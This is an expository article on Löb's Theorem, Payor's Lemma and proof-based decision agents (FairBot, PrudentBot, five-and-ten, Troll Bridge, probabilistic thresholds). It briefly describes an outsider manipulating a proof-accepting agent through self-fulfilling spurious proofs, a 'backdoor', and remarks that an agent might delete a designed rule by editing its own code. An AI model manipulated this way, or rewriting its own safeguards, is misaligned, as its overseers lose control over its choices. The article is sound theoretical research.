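In July 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander reported that the converse also holds. Start from A ↔ □B and suppose □(□A → B). Replacing A with □B gives □(□□B → B). Axiom 4 then gives □(□B → B), and Löb's Theorem gives □B, which is equivalent to A. So for any two sentences A and B, PA proves one rule if and only if it proves the other.

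An opponent that responds only to what is provable can't distinguish the two programs, but CliqueBot can because it compares source code. transhumanist_atom_understander suggests proving the equivalence once with Löb's Theorem, then using Payor's form to work out matches without the theorem. They warn that they are generalising from a few examples.

The equivalence assumes unlimited proof searches. Payor has sketched a limited version of his program. For each i up to some limit, it looks for a proof of at most i steps that if its own cooperation has a proof only slightly longer than i steps, then the opponent cooperates. He believes that two such programs both cooperate if both limits are large enough and both defect otherwise, but he has not published a proof.

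### Which logic each result needs

The table gives the weakest of K, K4 and GL in which each result holds. The results in the last two rows also hold in K4 with a suitable version of L as an extra premise.

| Result | Logic |
|---|---|
| Payor's Lemma | K |
| Two programs with Payor's condition cooperate | K |
| Three programs that each ask about the other two cooperate | K4 |
| Payor's condition implies FairBot's rule | K4 |
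| Two FairBots cooperate | GL |
| FairBot's rule implies Payor's condition | GL |

A single world with an arrow to itself, where both programs defect, shows why the last two results fail in K4. □B is false there, so A defects, as FairBot's rule requires. But □A is also false, so □A → B is true. The only arrow leads back to the same world, so □(□A → B) is true too, and Payor's condition would require A to cooperate.

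In the story about days, this world is like a past with no beginning. Two FairBots could have stayed at home every day, each because the other had stayed at home the day before. GL rules this out by requiring a first day. Every sentence beginning with □ is true on that day, so both FairBots come then and every day after. Players with Payor's condition could not have stayed at home forever, even without a first day. If neither had ever come, neither would ever have been betrayed, so their condition would have required both to come.

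The same world is a counterexample to Löb's Theorem in K when the programs' rules are premises. If x is "both FairBots cooperate", □x → x follows from the rules, but x is false in this world. The premises are needed because K alone proves □x → x only when it also proves x. Adding L as a premise would rule out this world, because with x false, L would have to be true exactly when it is false. This world is not a counterexample to Payor's Lemma, because the lemma's hypothesis fails there.

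K is enough to derive the hypothesis of Löb's Theorem, □x → x, from that of Payor's Lemma, □(□x → x) → x. The converse also needs GL's axiom, □(□x → x) → □x, which combines with □x → x to give Payor's hypothesis. abramdemski points out that this step relies on the equivalence of trust, □(□x → x), and belief, □x, which depends on Löb's Theorem and so fails for beliefs held with less than certainty.

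In the weaker logic K, two programs with Payor's condition still cooperate, but the proof that nobody can exploit them no longer works. Suppose Bob never comes, and "provable" means only "true the day before". Ann comes on the first day and stays at home on the second and third. She comes again on the fourth, because she had stayed at home on the second, so Bob's absence on the third was not a betrayal. She continues this way, coming on half of all days.

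If "provable" means "true on every earlier day", axiom 4 holds, and Ann never comes again after the first day. In a comment under *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, the same change turns FairBot from a tit-for-tat player into one that always defects once its opponent has defected.

### Whether there is only one FairBot

Two rules that look very different define the same program, FairBot. This raises the question of whether, among programs whose rules depend only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move in the current game, FairBot is the only one that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy.

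The answer, which came in August 2026, depends on how deeply the rule nests its boxes. If there is no box inside another (modal depth 1), the rule can distinguish only four cases:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and does not prove that it defects.
2. PA proves that the opponent defects, and does not prove that it cooperates.
3. PA proves neither.
4. PA proves both, because it is inconsistent.

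An unexploitable program can't cooperate in case 2, which includes DefectBot, or in case 3, which includes an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. This leaves four possible rules. A program that never cooperates is DefectBot, and one that cooperates only in case 4 also never cooperates in practice. A program that cooperates only in case 1 is the simplest WaitFairBot, which defects against its copy because PA can't prove that the copy cooperates. The program that cooperates in cases 1 and 4 is FairBot, so FairBot is the only unexploitable program at depth 1 that cooperates with its copy.

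Suppose a program cooperates exactly when □□B holds, meaning that PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates (B). If PA is sound, □□B implies □B, which implies B, so no opponent can exploit the program. When the program plays a copy of itself, the rule becomes A ↔ □□A. Axiom 4 then gives □A → A, and by Löb's Theorem both cooperate. The same is true of rules with three or more boxes and of a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1.

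Because PA is sound, □□B is true exactly when □B is, so FairBot and the new program always make the same choice against the same B. They differ only in what other programs can prove about them. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot exactly when PA is consistent, which PA+1 can prove. The new program does so exactly when PA does not prove its own inconsistency. This is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. So PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the new program, which defects in return.

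### Does Payor's condition describe a choice?

Payor mainly objects that Löb's approach is a poor model of deciding. Two FairBots cooperate because there is a proof that they will, and that proof exists because they would act on it. Payor wants agents that see that mutual cooperation is available and choose it. In his version, Ann notices that Bob's decision depends on whether he can prove that she is coming. She treats this as something she controls, rather than trying to work it out, and asks what Bob would do if he could prove it.

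Since FairBot makes the same moves, the objection must be to the reasoning behind them. Payor's version is easier to follow as deliberation, but its arrow is still a material implication, so □A → B is true whenever A has no proof. Payor called the formula a poor imitation of a counterfactual and was surprised that it worked so well.

Payor and transhumanist_atom_understander also disagree about the inner box. Payor has come to think that "act if you can prove that acting leads to the goal" is the more natural rule, and that asking about provable action may be a bit of a hack. transhumanist_atom_understander defends the box because an opponent in this game responds to what it can prove about an action, not to the action itself. The box also matters in K, where two programs with the rule A ↔ □(A → B) can fail to cooperate. This happens in a model of two worlds that have arrows only to each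 other, with a different program defecting in each world.

Ann and PrudentBot cooperate under Payor's approach. Some worried that they wouldn't, because supposing □A might amount to pretending to be CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so Ann would then wrongly expect it to defect against her. Payor answers that the simulated opponent still has Ann's full source code, along with a proof that she cooperates in this one game, so PrudentBot can still work out that she defects against DefectBot.

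### The search for a prudent version

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, but it relies on a test against DefectBot, which several people in the discussion thought arbitrary. transhumanist_atom_understander proposed a rule with no third program:

A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B)

The program, A, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates if A provably cooperates, and defects if A provably defects. A does defect against CooperateBot, but unfortunately it also defects against FairBot. To meet the second condition, PA would have to prove that FairBot defects if there is a proof that A defects. But FairBot would cooperate if there were also a proof that A cooperates, and PA can't rule out having both proofs without proving its own consistency. transhumanist_atom_understander found that assuming consistency in the real world does not help, because the assumption has to hold inside the simulated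 world.

An obvious repair is to search for the second proof in PA+1, but the program then cooperates with both FairBot and CooperateBot. It defects against CooperateBot only if its second search fails, so a PA proof that it defects would also prove that some proof doesn't exist, and hence that PA is consistent. PA+1 can show that PA has no proof that the program defects. The statement "If there is a proof that I defect, CooperateBot defects" is then true because its first part is false, and the program accepts it.

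Barasz and colleagues proved that a program whose rule involves no third program can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot. So as long as □ means provability in the usual sense, a program that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot needs a test involving a third program, such as the one against DefectBot.

A reader proposed SharkBot, which requires the absence of a proof where the earlier program required a second proof. It cooperates if it proves □A → B, unless PA proves that SharkBot's defection is provable and that the opponent cooperates anyway. Another reader liked that if SharkBot ran out of time on the second test, it would cooperate, whereas the earlier program would defect without having shown that the opponent would still cooperate. Payor agreed that a program should exploit an opponent only when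 it has positive evidence that this will work.

SharkBot's proposer expected it to cooperate with FairBot and with its own copy. With unlimited searches, however, FairBot exploits it. SharkBot cooperates only if a certain proof doesn't exist, so PA can't prove that SharkBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. SharkBot still cooperates and gets 0, because FairBot's code guarantees □A → B and PA doesn't prove the second claim, which would amount to proving PA's inconsistency. Two SharkBots defect against each other, because each would need a proof that implies PA's consistency.

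Payor had warned that such rules have problems when □ covers proofs of every length. His latest idea is to compare proof lengths. The program looks for the shortest proof that cooperating would lead the opponent to cooperate. It then searches somewhat longer, up to a fixed budget, for a proof that the opponent would cooperate even if the program defected. If it finds only the first proof, it cooperates. Because the budget is fixed, an opponent can tell how far it must look to be sure that the program won't defect after all. Payor has not checked whether this works. The opponent would need a short proof that a long search fails, and PrudentBot faces the same difficulty when its searches are limited.

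## An agent that chooses its action by searching for proofs

The sprinkler program, FairBot and Critch's groups all work towards an outcome that a programmer picked in advance. abramdemski turns the positive reading of Löb's Theorem into a general decision procedure where the agent finds the outcome itself. For each action a, the agent searches for sentences x such that it can prove a → x. It then takes the action with the best proved consequence.

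abramdemski admits that this is a roundabout description of a fairly intuitive method, looking for actions with good consequences. The link to Löb's Theorem is that the agent ends up endorsing the x it finds. Suppose PA proves a → x, and x is better than anything the agent can prove about its other actions. If x had a proof, the agent would take a, and x would follow. So □x → x holds. In easy cases the agent doesn't need the theorem, because the proof of a → x is already enough to make it act.

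### Chocolate and Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* starts with the question "Would you like some chocolate?" You get some if and only if you answer yes. Slepnev wants to define the correct decision, however much reasoning it takes, rather than describe how people decide.

The formal version has two programs, the agent and the world. The world runs the agent's program and returns a number U for how well things turned out. Let chocolate be worth 1. PA proves from the world's code that "if the agent answers yes, U = 1" and "if the agent answers no, U = 0". The agent compares the two numbers and answers yes.

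The method can also handle harder problems than the chocolate example. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) applies it to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Many people would take both, reasoning that their choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

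In the formal version, the world program runs the agent's program once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. Both runs give the same answer, so PA proves that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The agent therefore takes only the second box. For the same reason, it cooperates with its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it can prove that cooperation yields 2 and defection yields 1. The "UDT" in the title stands for updateless decision theory. Wei Dai proposed it for cases like these, where the world may depend on what the agent's program decides as well as on what the agent physically causes.

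### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The world program returns the amount the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant's agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get m, and if I take $10, I get n", where m and n can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which m is larger than n, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

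The search could succeed even though $10 is more than $5. To see how, let F stand for "the agent takes $5", T for "the agent takes $10", and P for the sentence (F → U = 5) ∧ (T → U = 0).

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → F | The agent's code |
| 2 | F → U = 5 | The world's code |
| 3 | F → ¬T | The agent takes only one bill |
| 4 | F → P | Lines 2 and 3; T → U = 0 is true if T is false |
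| 5 | □P → P | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | P | Line 5, by Löb's Theorem |

The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5. It has proved nothing false, because "If I take $10, I get nothing" is true when the agent doesn't take the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. If the agent's search has a length limit, the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's Theorem, like Critch's. Searching longer doesn't help the agent, because one that stops early finds no proof and takes the $10, while one that searches long enough finds the spurious proof and takes the $5.

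Replacing the arrow with conditional probability causes a different problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns probability zero to taking the $10, so calculating its expected payoff from taking the $10 means dividing by zero.

People have no trouble with this choice, although they can have equally strange thoughts about the option they reject. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might say that they would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd prediction is harmless because it is about the worse option. The agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it doesn't take that option and never tests the prediction.

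### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is slightly biased toward the $5, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied an agent that treats its actions more evenly. For each action, it goes through the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this amount" has a proof. It then takes the action with the highest recorded amount. To keep the search from running forever, he gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given sentence has a proof.

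Suppose the agent tests $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the $5". If PA proved F, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Every sentence beginning "if I take $10" would then have a proof, including "if I take $10, I get nothing". The agent tests that sentence first for the $10 bill, so it would record $0 for that bill and $5 for the $5 bill, and take the $5. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □F → F. By Löb's Theorem, PA proves F, and the agent takes the $5.

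Suppose the agent instead starts by testing whether taking the $10 bill yields $10. A proof follows directly from the world's code, so the agent records $10 and takes the bill. Only the order of the tests has changed, since the axioms and the world are the same as before.

The bad argument works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent searches through proofs. Otherwise PA can't derive "the agent finds this proof before any other" from "a proof of this sentence exists". PA also can't prove both □F → F and □T → T for the same agent, because by Löb's Theorem it would then prove that the agent both takes and leaves each bill.

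But an outsider who supplies the proofs can steer the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts any valid proof that some action is best. A second program looks for a proof of the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and every other action yields at most 5" and gives it to the agent if it finds one. The agent would then take action 1 and get 5, which makes the sentence true. So by Löb's Theorem the proof exists, and the agent gets 5 in a world where another action yields 10, even though it checked the proof and the proof was valid. *Pitfalls with proofs* (2022) describes this weakness as a backdoor for manipulating a robot.

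One remedy is for the agent to read short proofs first. This works in the simple problem, where a few lines are enough to show what each bill is worth. But suppose the world program carries out a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A proof that taking the $10 bill pays $10 has to follow the calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip the calculation because it only needs to show that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, so it may be shorter. If the calculation instead ended in a payment of $0, the agent might take the $5 because of the same spurious proof, and $5 would then be the correct choice.

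### Fatalism and the opposite policy

Benson-Tilsen's first agent satisfies □F → F, so it takes the $5 if it believes that it will. This is the reliability condition applied to a bad outcome. The commenter on abramdemski's post calls it harmful fatalism and objects that such an agent follows its destiny when it ought to be choosing. Two CUPODs defect because their programmers made defection the response to a proof, but the five-and-ten agent's programmer asked only for the better bill. Its fatalism came from using a material implication to express what each bill would yield.

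For a bad x, the commenter suggests that an agent might want the policy □x → ¬x, under which it prevents x if it ever believes x. Suppose PA can verify from the code that the agent has this policy. Then PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □x. By axiom 4, □□x.
2. The policy itself has a proof, so □(□x → ¬x). By distributivity, □□x → □¬x.
3. Steps 1 and 2 give □¬x.
4. PA therefore proves both x and its negation, so □⊥.

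This establishes ⊢ □x → □⊥. The agent believes x only if its proof system is inconsistent, so a consistent agent never believes x.

As the commenter points out, x may happen anyway, because the policy covers only what the agent does once it believes x, and it never does believe x. The outcome depends on what the agent does when it has no belief about x. Suppose a sprinkler starts out switched on, and the program switches it off only if it finds a proof that it will never do so. Let x be "the program never switches the sprinkler off". The code guarantees x ↔ ¬□x, so x amounts to Gödel's sentence "I am not provable". If PA is consistent, the program never finds a proof, and the garden floods. If the sprinkler had started out switched off, and nothing else in the code switched it on, the garden would have stayed dry.

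### Acting against any proof of what one will do

The best-known repair of the five-and-ten agent applies this opposite policy to the agent's own choice. Vladimir Nesov proposed that the agent should look for a proof that it will not take some action before it considers any consequences. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People who work on these agents call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

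If x is "I don't take the $10", the rule is an instance of □x → ¬x. If PA is sound, it never proves that the agent leaves the $10, because the agent would then take it. PA therefore can't prove the spurious conditional "if I take $10, I get nothing". It proves "if I take $10, I get $10" from the world's code, and the two together would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. So the agent finds only true conditionals and takes the $10. It also leaves the $5, but it could not have proved this in PA beforehand.

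For Benson-Tilsen's agents, the equivalent of the chicken rule is to test the highest possible amount first for every action. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would record the highest amount for that action, so such a proof can't make the action look bad. Benson-Tilsen showed that only this order is guaranteed to work, because with any other order the agent passes over the best action in some world.

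He didn't like the result. An agent that plays chicken deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do, and it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that works with probabilities. A rule that tells such an agent to take any action that has probability zero may only make that probability infinitely small instead.

### Uncertainty and experiments

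Demski and Garrabrant doubt the common suggestion that the problem goes away for real machines, which can't be sure of their own behaviour because their hardware might fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same bad argument within that 95%.

Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that the agent imagines its alternatives sensibly. In one of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would have many other problems. So it expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left. If this is the only reason it ever goes left, its reasoning is flawed, even though every probability it uses may be accurate.

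The agent could instead occasionally try each action, at random moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. It would soon discover that the $10 bill is worth $10. But an action taken once at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or might not think it worth punishing. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. An applicant who had learned about theft only from random thefts would therefore misjudge the consequences of such a policy.

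### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge*, in which Abram Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a harder problem. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through the stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll blows it up and the payoff is −10. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

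Let C stand for "the agent crosses". A simple agent, based on the one in Eisenstat's original example, crosses exactly when PA proves C → U = 10. This agent has a version of the chicken rule built in, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't cross, PA would also prove C → U = 10, and the agent would cross.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C → □(C → U = 10) | The agent's code |
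| 2 | C → □C | The agent crosses only if a proof exists, and PA can check that proof |
| 3 | C → □(U = 10) | Lines 1 and 2, by distributivity |
| 4 | C → □¬□⊥ | Line 3; U is 10 only if PA is consistent |
| 5 | C → □⊥ | Line 4 and Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove |
| 6 | C → U = −10 | Line 5 and the troll's rule |

The agent wades through the stream, having proved that the bridge would have blown up.

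Staying off the bridge is defensible. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent is sure crossing would set off the explosion, when it ought to be unsure. It also reasons as though its choice of route could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A reader replied that the argument sounds sane when put in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I proved my own consistency, which means I am inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake. The reader said that a player whose skill varies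 from day to day might have good reason to think this way, and Demski agreed. He still maintained a narrower point, that it is crazy to call a move dumb because bad moves would follow it if the only reason to expect bad moves is that this one was dumb. He wasn't sure that the proof in the table has this flaw, and thought a version with probabilities supported his point better.

In that version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It has an explicit chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the route with the higher expected value, and wades if the two values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

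Let y be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and suppose y has a proof. The agent is then certain of y and expects −10 from crossing, which is worse than wading. Only the chicken rule could still make it cross, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that □y → y. By Löb's Theorem, y has a proof, and the agent never crosses.

This is a plain mistake, because the agent isn't weighing a risk. It would still refuse to cross for a gain of 10 if the loss were a millionth of a point instead of 10. It refuses no matter how confident it initially is in its own logic. Random experiments don't help if the troll also counts them as a dumb reason to cross. Demski reports that one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

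So the chicken rule blocks one set of self-fulfilling proofs but allows another. Demski doesn't recommend dropping it, since the five-and-ten proofs it blocks are much more common. He leaves open the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will have to accept this weakness.

### Telling real consequences from spurious ones

Eisenstat devised the example to test a different repair, Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that x is what would really happen after a if a → x has a short enough proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version of the bridge in which the agent's search has a length limit. The proof that crossing is bad stays short, growing only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that crossing is good has to be longer than the limit, because the agent would cross if it found one, so the short proof gives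 the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another measure of the distance between an action and its consequences, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

He thinks the trouble is that the proof runs causally backwards. Lines 1 and 2 of the table go from the crossing back to its cause, the successful search, and the rest of the argument depends on what that success would imply about PA. The reasoning is valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if they crossed. The standard method in causal diagrams is to cut the links between an action and its causes and then follow only the links that lead forward from the action, but nobody has a good equivalent for proofs.

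*Pitfalls with proofs* recommends distinguishing what follows from adding "I cross" to your premises from what would happen if you crossed. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still expect that it would get across if it tried. It might cross for that reason, so the step from □y to y fails and Löb's Theorem doesn't apply. This blocks the argument, but the suggestion is incomplete without another way for the agent to work out what would happen if it crossed. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for embedded agents needs an account of counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose first part is logically impossible. A conditional that begins "If I took the $10" is a counterpossible for an agent whose code settles that it won't.

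### When the belief is a reason to act

The commenter decides whether to use Löb's Theorem or Payor's Lemma by asking whether believing x, or knowing that the group is ready for x, makes x easier to choose.

The five-and-ten agent fails this test. Believing that it will take the $5 doesn't change what either option is worth, so the belief gives it no reason to take the $5. The three playground donors pass, because a donor who believes the other two will give does better by giving too. Knowing that the group is ready to act can reassure a donor in the same way, even before anyone believes the playground will go ahead.

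In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a proof that the opponent cooperates makes cooperation safe, but defecting would score 3 instead of 2. FairBot's rule is still a good one to submit, because the opponent reads it before moving. The belief that the opponent will cooperate is therefore a reason to cooperate only when the player is choosing a program, not a single move.

To apply the test, an agent has to compare x with the alternatives, which brings back the problem of the two bills. If it relies on material implications, it may prove that taking the $10 gets it nothing, and then taking the $5 passes the test too.

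### A procedure based on Payor's Lemma

abramdemski also tried to build a decision procedure on Payor's Lemma, by setting the two results side by side and working down from each theorem to the proofs an agent should search for. With Löb's Theorem, the agent arranges for belief in a good x to make x true. With Payor's Lemma, it would arrange for trust in x to make x true.

The Löb-based agent looks for proofs of a → x. One natural counterpart would look for proofs of a → (□x → x), meaning "if I take this action, belief in x would be reliable". abramdemski expects the two procedures to be closely related when □ means provability, since PA proves □x → x exactly when it proves x.

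Reliability is a weaker condition than x itself, though, and an agent that searches for it can fail to tell a good action from a bad one, as in the five-and-ten problem. Let x be "the agent gets $10", let □ mean provability in PA, and let the agent search for its proofs in PA+1. Suppose the agent takes the $5. PA can prove what the agent's program does, so it proves that the agent gets only $5. If PA also proved x, it would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom of PA+1 rules out. So PA doesn't prove x, and □x → x is true because □x is false. The agent has therefore proved that belief in getting $10 would be reliable if it took the $5. It can prove the same about taking the $10, so the two bills look equally good. For the same reason, an agent in one of Critch's groups can cooperate with a defector when its own system is strong enough to prove that the group will never agree.

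abramdemski was unsure that this was the right way to extend the analogy, and didn't think the result generalised Critch's rule. That rule refers to everyone in the group, so a general version would seem to need information about who the other agents are. abramdemski thought it unnatural to supply this from outside, since an embedded agent would have to find the others in its environment for itself. The two procedures also come apart once beliefs are less than certain, and abramdemski did not yet know what a Payor-based agent should do then.

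## Groups whose members are only fairly sure

All the agents so far act only on proofs, and small differences between their proof systems can decide whether they cooperate. PrudentBot, for instance, cooperates with its own copy only if it makes one of its two searches in PA+1. Abram Demski thinks this makes cooperation too fragile. An agent that thinks PA and PA+1 are both very probably sound shouldn't care much which one it uses.

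People rarely have proofs about each other. Ann may know Bob well and still be only 95% sure that he will come to move the piano. So let □x now mean that the agent's probability for x is above some threshold c, such as 0.9. The agent still has a proof system, and ⊢ keeps its old meaning. But the system's language now has a symbol p for the agent's own probabilities, so □x is the sentence p(x) > c.

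### What a threshold does to distributivity

Let x be "the ferry sails" and y be "Ann arrives", over 100 equally likely days. On 82 days the ferry sails and Ann arrives. On 9 it sails without her, and on the other 9 it doesn't sail and she doesn't arrive. x → y fails only when the ferry sails without Ann, so it is true on 91 days. The ferry also sails on 91 days, but Ann arrives on only 82.

With a threshold of 0.9, an agent with these probabilities believes x and x → y but does not believe y, so distributivity fails. If the two premises each have a probability above c, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability above 2c − 1, which is 0.8 when c is 0.9. This lower bound falls as premises are added, and ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each may guarantee nothing about a conclusion that depends on all of them.

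### Trust without belief

Now let x be "the ferry sinks tomorrow", and suppose Ann gives this one chance in a thousand. She is sure that she doesn't believe x, so she is also sure of □x → x, which is true whenever □x is false. She therefore has trust in x, □(□x → x), without belief in x. As Demski puts it, someone can think "my belief about x is very probably very accurate" and still give x a low probability. Löb's principle, which leads from trust to belief, would imply that Ann believes the ferry will sink.

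An even simpler counterexample uses 0 = 1. Any sensible assignment of probabilities gives zero to a sentence that the system refutes, so the system can prove p(0 = 1) = 0. It can then prove ¬□⊥, which says that it isn't confident of 0 = 1, and hence □⊥ → ⊥. If Löb's Theorem held for this □, the system would also prove 0 = 1, so the theorem is false for threshold belief in any consistent system of this kind. The same argument doesn't work when □ means provability, because by Gödel's second theorem the system can't prove that it will never find a proof of 0 = 1.

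Löb's own argument fails in two places. The sentence L now means "if I am confident of L, then x". The argument derives x by combining belief in L with belief in □L, but with a confidence threshold of 0.9, this guarantees x a probability of only 0.8. The argument also needs axiom 4, □L → □□L, which requires a confident agent to be confident that it is confident.

This leads to a contradiction. Let λ be the sentence "I am not confident of λ", and suppose the agent is confident of λ. By axiom 4 it is also confident that it is confident of λ, which is the negation of λ. It then gives more than 0.9 to both λ and its negation, which is impossible. So the agent is not confident of λ. But that is λ itself, so the agent has proved λ and must give it probability 1. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) gives this argument for belief with probability 1,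 and it works for any threshold of at least one half.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the failure of Löb's Theorem removes an obstacle to agents trusting their own reasoning. But the failure is a problem for FairBot. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they are more than 90% sure that the other will. If both are certain of mutual cooperation, they cooperate and are right. If both are certain of mutual defection, they defect and are also right. Löb's Theorem rules out the second outcome for programs that search for proofs, but nothing rules it out here.

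### The six lines with weaker rules

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, noticed that Payor's proof doesn't need full distributivity. He introduced the result with the question "too good to be true?" and asked readers to check his maths. The proof uses two rules:

- If ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x.
- If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ □x → □y.

They follow from assuming that p assigns probability 1 to every proved sentence, and that if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ p(x) ≤ p(y).

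The second rule requires a proof of x → y, whereas distributivity requires only a belief in it. In the ferry example, x → y had a probability of 91%. If the agent had proved x → y, the 9 days on which the ferry sails without Ann would be impossible, and Ann's arrival would be at least as probable as the sailing.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Ordinary logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, by the second rule |
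| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4, by the first rule |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3 |

This proof differs from the original only in the reason for line 2. The sentence □x → x is true whenever x is, so it can't be less probable than x. If x has a probability of 0.93, for example, then □x → x has a probability of at least 0.93.

The lemma therefore holds in a logic even weaker than K. The proof that two programs with Payor's condition cooperate also works in that logic, because it needs only the same two rules. The proof that nobody can exploit them uses axiom 4, so it does not work there.

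### Sentences about their own probability

Demski wasn't sure his assumptions were consistent in any interesting way. The two assumptions about p are consistent by themselves, but only because one could give every sentence probability 1, including the false ones. To rule this out, he proposed also assuming that a refuted sentence has probability 0 and that p(x) + p(y) = p(x ∧ y) + p(x ∨ y), where ∨ means "or".

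These could conflict with sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half", which exist because p is part of the language it assigns probabilities to. If the sentence's probability is 0.3, the sentence is true, and an agent that knows this should give it 1. If its probability is 0.7, the sentence is false, and the agent should give it 0. Demski could not tell whether such sentences would produce a contradiction. He conjectured that some form of the lemma would hold in many theories of self-referential probability, and called his proof very limited evidence for this.

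Cieśliński and colleagues had in effect answered the question a year earlier. Their theory RKf adds a symbol for probability to a theory of the rational numbers that contains PA. They proved that RKf is consistent, and all four of Demski's assumptions follow from it. The agents' policies need no further axioms, since the method that produced Löb's sentence L can also produce sentences that satisfy the agents' rules. So the probabilistic lemma is a theorem of at least one consistent system.

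The consistency proof uses a model in which every sentence has probability 0 or 1. A related construction also allows 1/2. These models show that the axioms don't contradict each other, but they don't describe a realistic agent with a normal range of doubts.

RKf also allows little self-knowledge. A natural way to express trust in one's own probabilities is the principle that, given that my probability for x is a, x has probability a. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought this uncontroversial, but adding it to RKf for every x produces a contradiction. Let μ be "my probability for μ is below 1". Given that its probability is 1, μ is false, so its conditional probability is 0, but the principle requires 1. The agent could avoid this only by giving probability 0 to "my probability for μ is 1". But that sentence is the negation of μ, so the agent would give μ probability 1, could prove that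 it did, and would have to give the same sentence probability 1.

### Kumar's construction

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to supply a consistent basis from an older result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), presenting it as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can still contain its own probability function if the function represents its own values slightly imprecisely.

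Write P(x) for the probability that the system actually gives x, and p(x) for the symbol inside the language. The reflection principle is:

If a < P(x) < b, then P(a < p(x) < b) = 1, for all rational numbers a and b.

If P(x) is 0.3, the system is certain that p(x) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain that p(x) is exactly 0.3. This lets it handle the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half" by giving it a probability of exactly one half and remaining unsure whether p of that sentence is below one half.

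To derive Demski's two rules, Kumar assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. If ⊢ x, then P(x) = 1. By the reflection principle, the system then assigns probability 1 to p(x) > 0.9, so by the same assumption ⊢ □x. A longer argument of the same kind gives the second rule.

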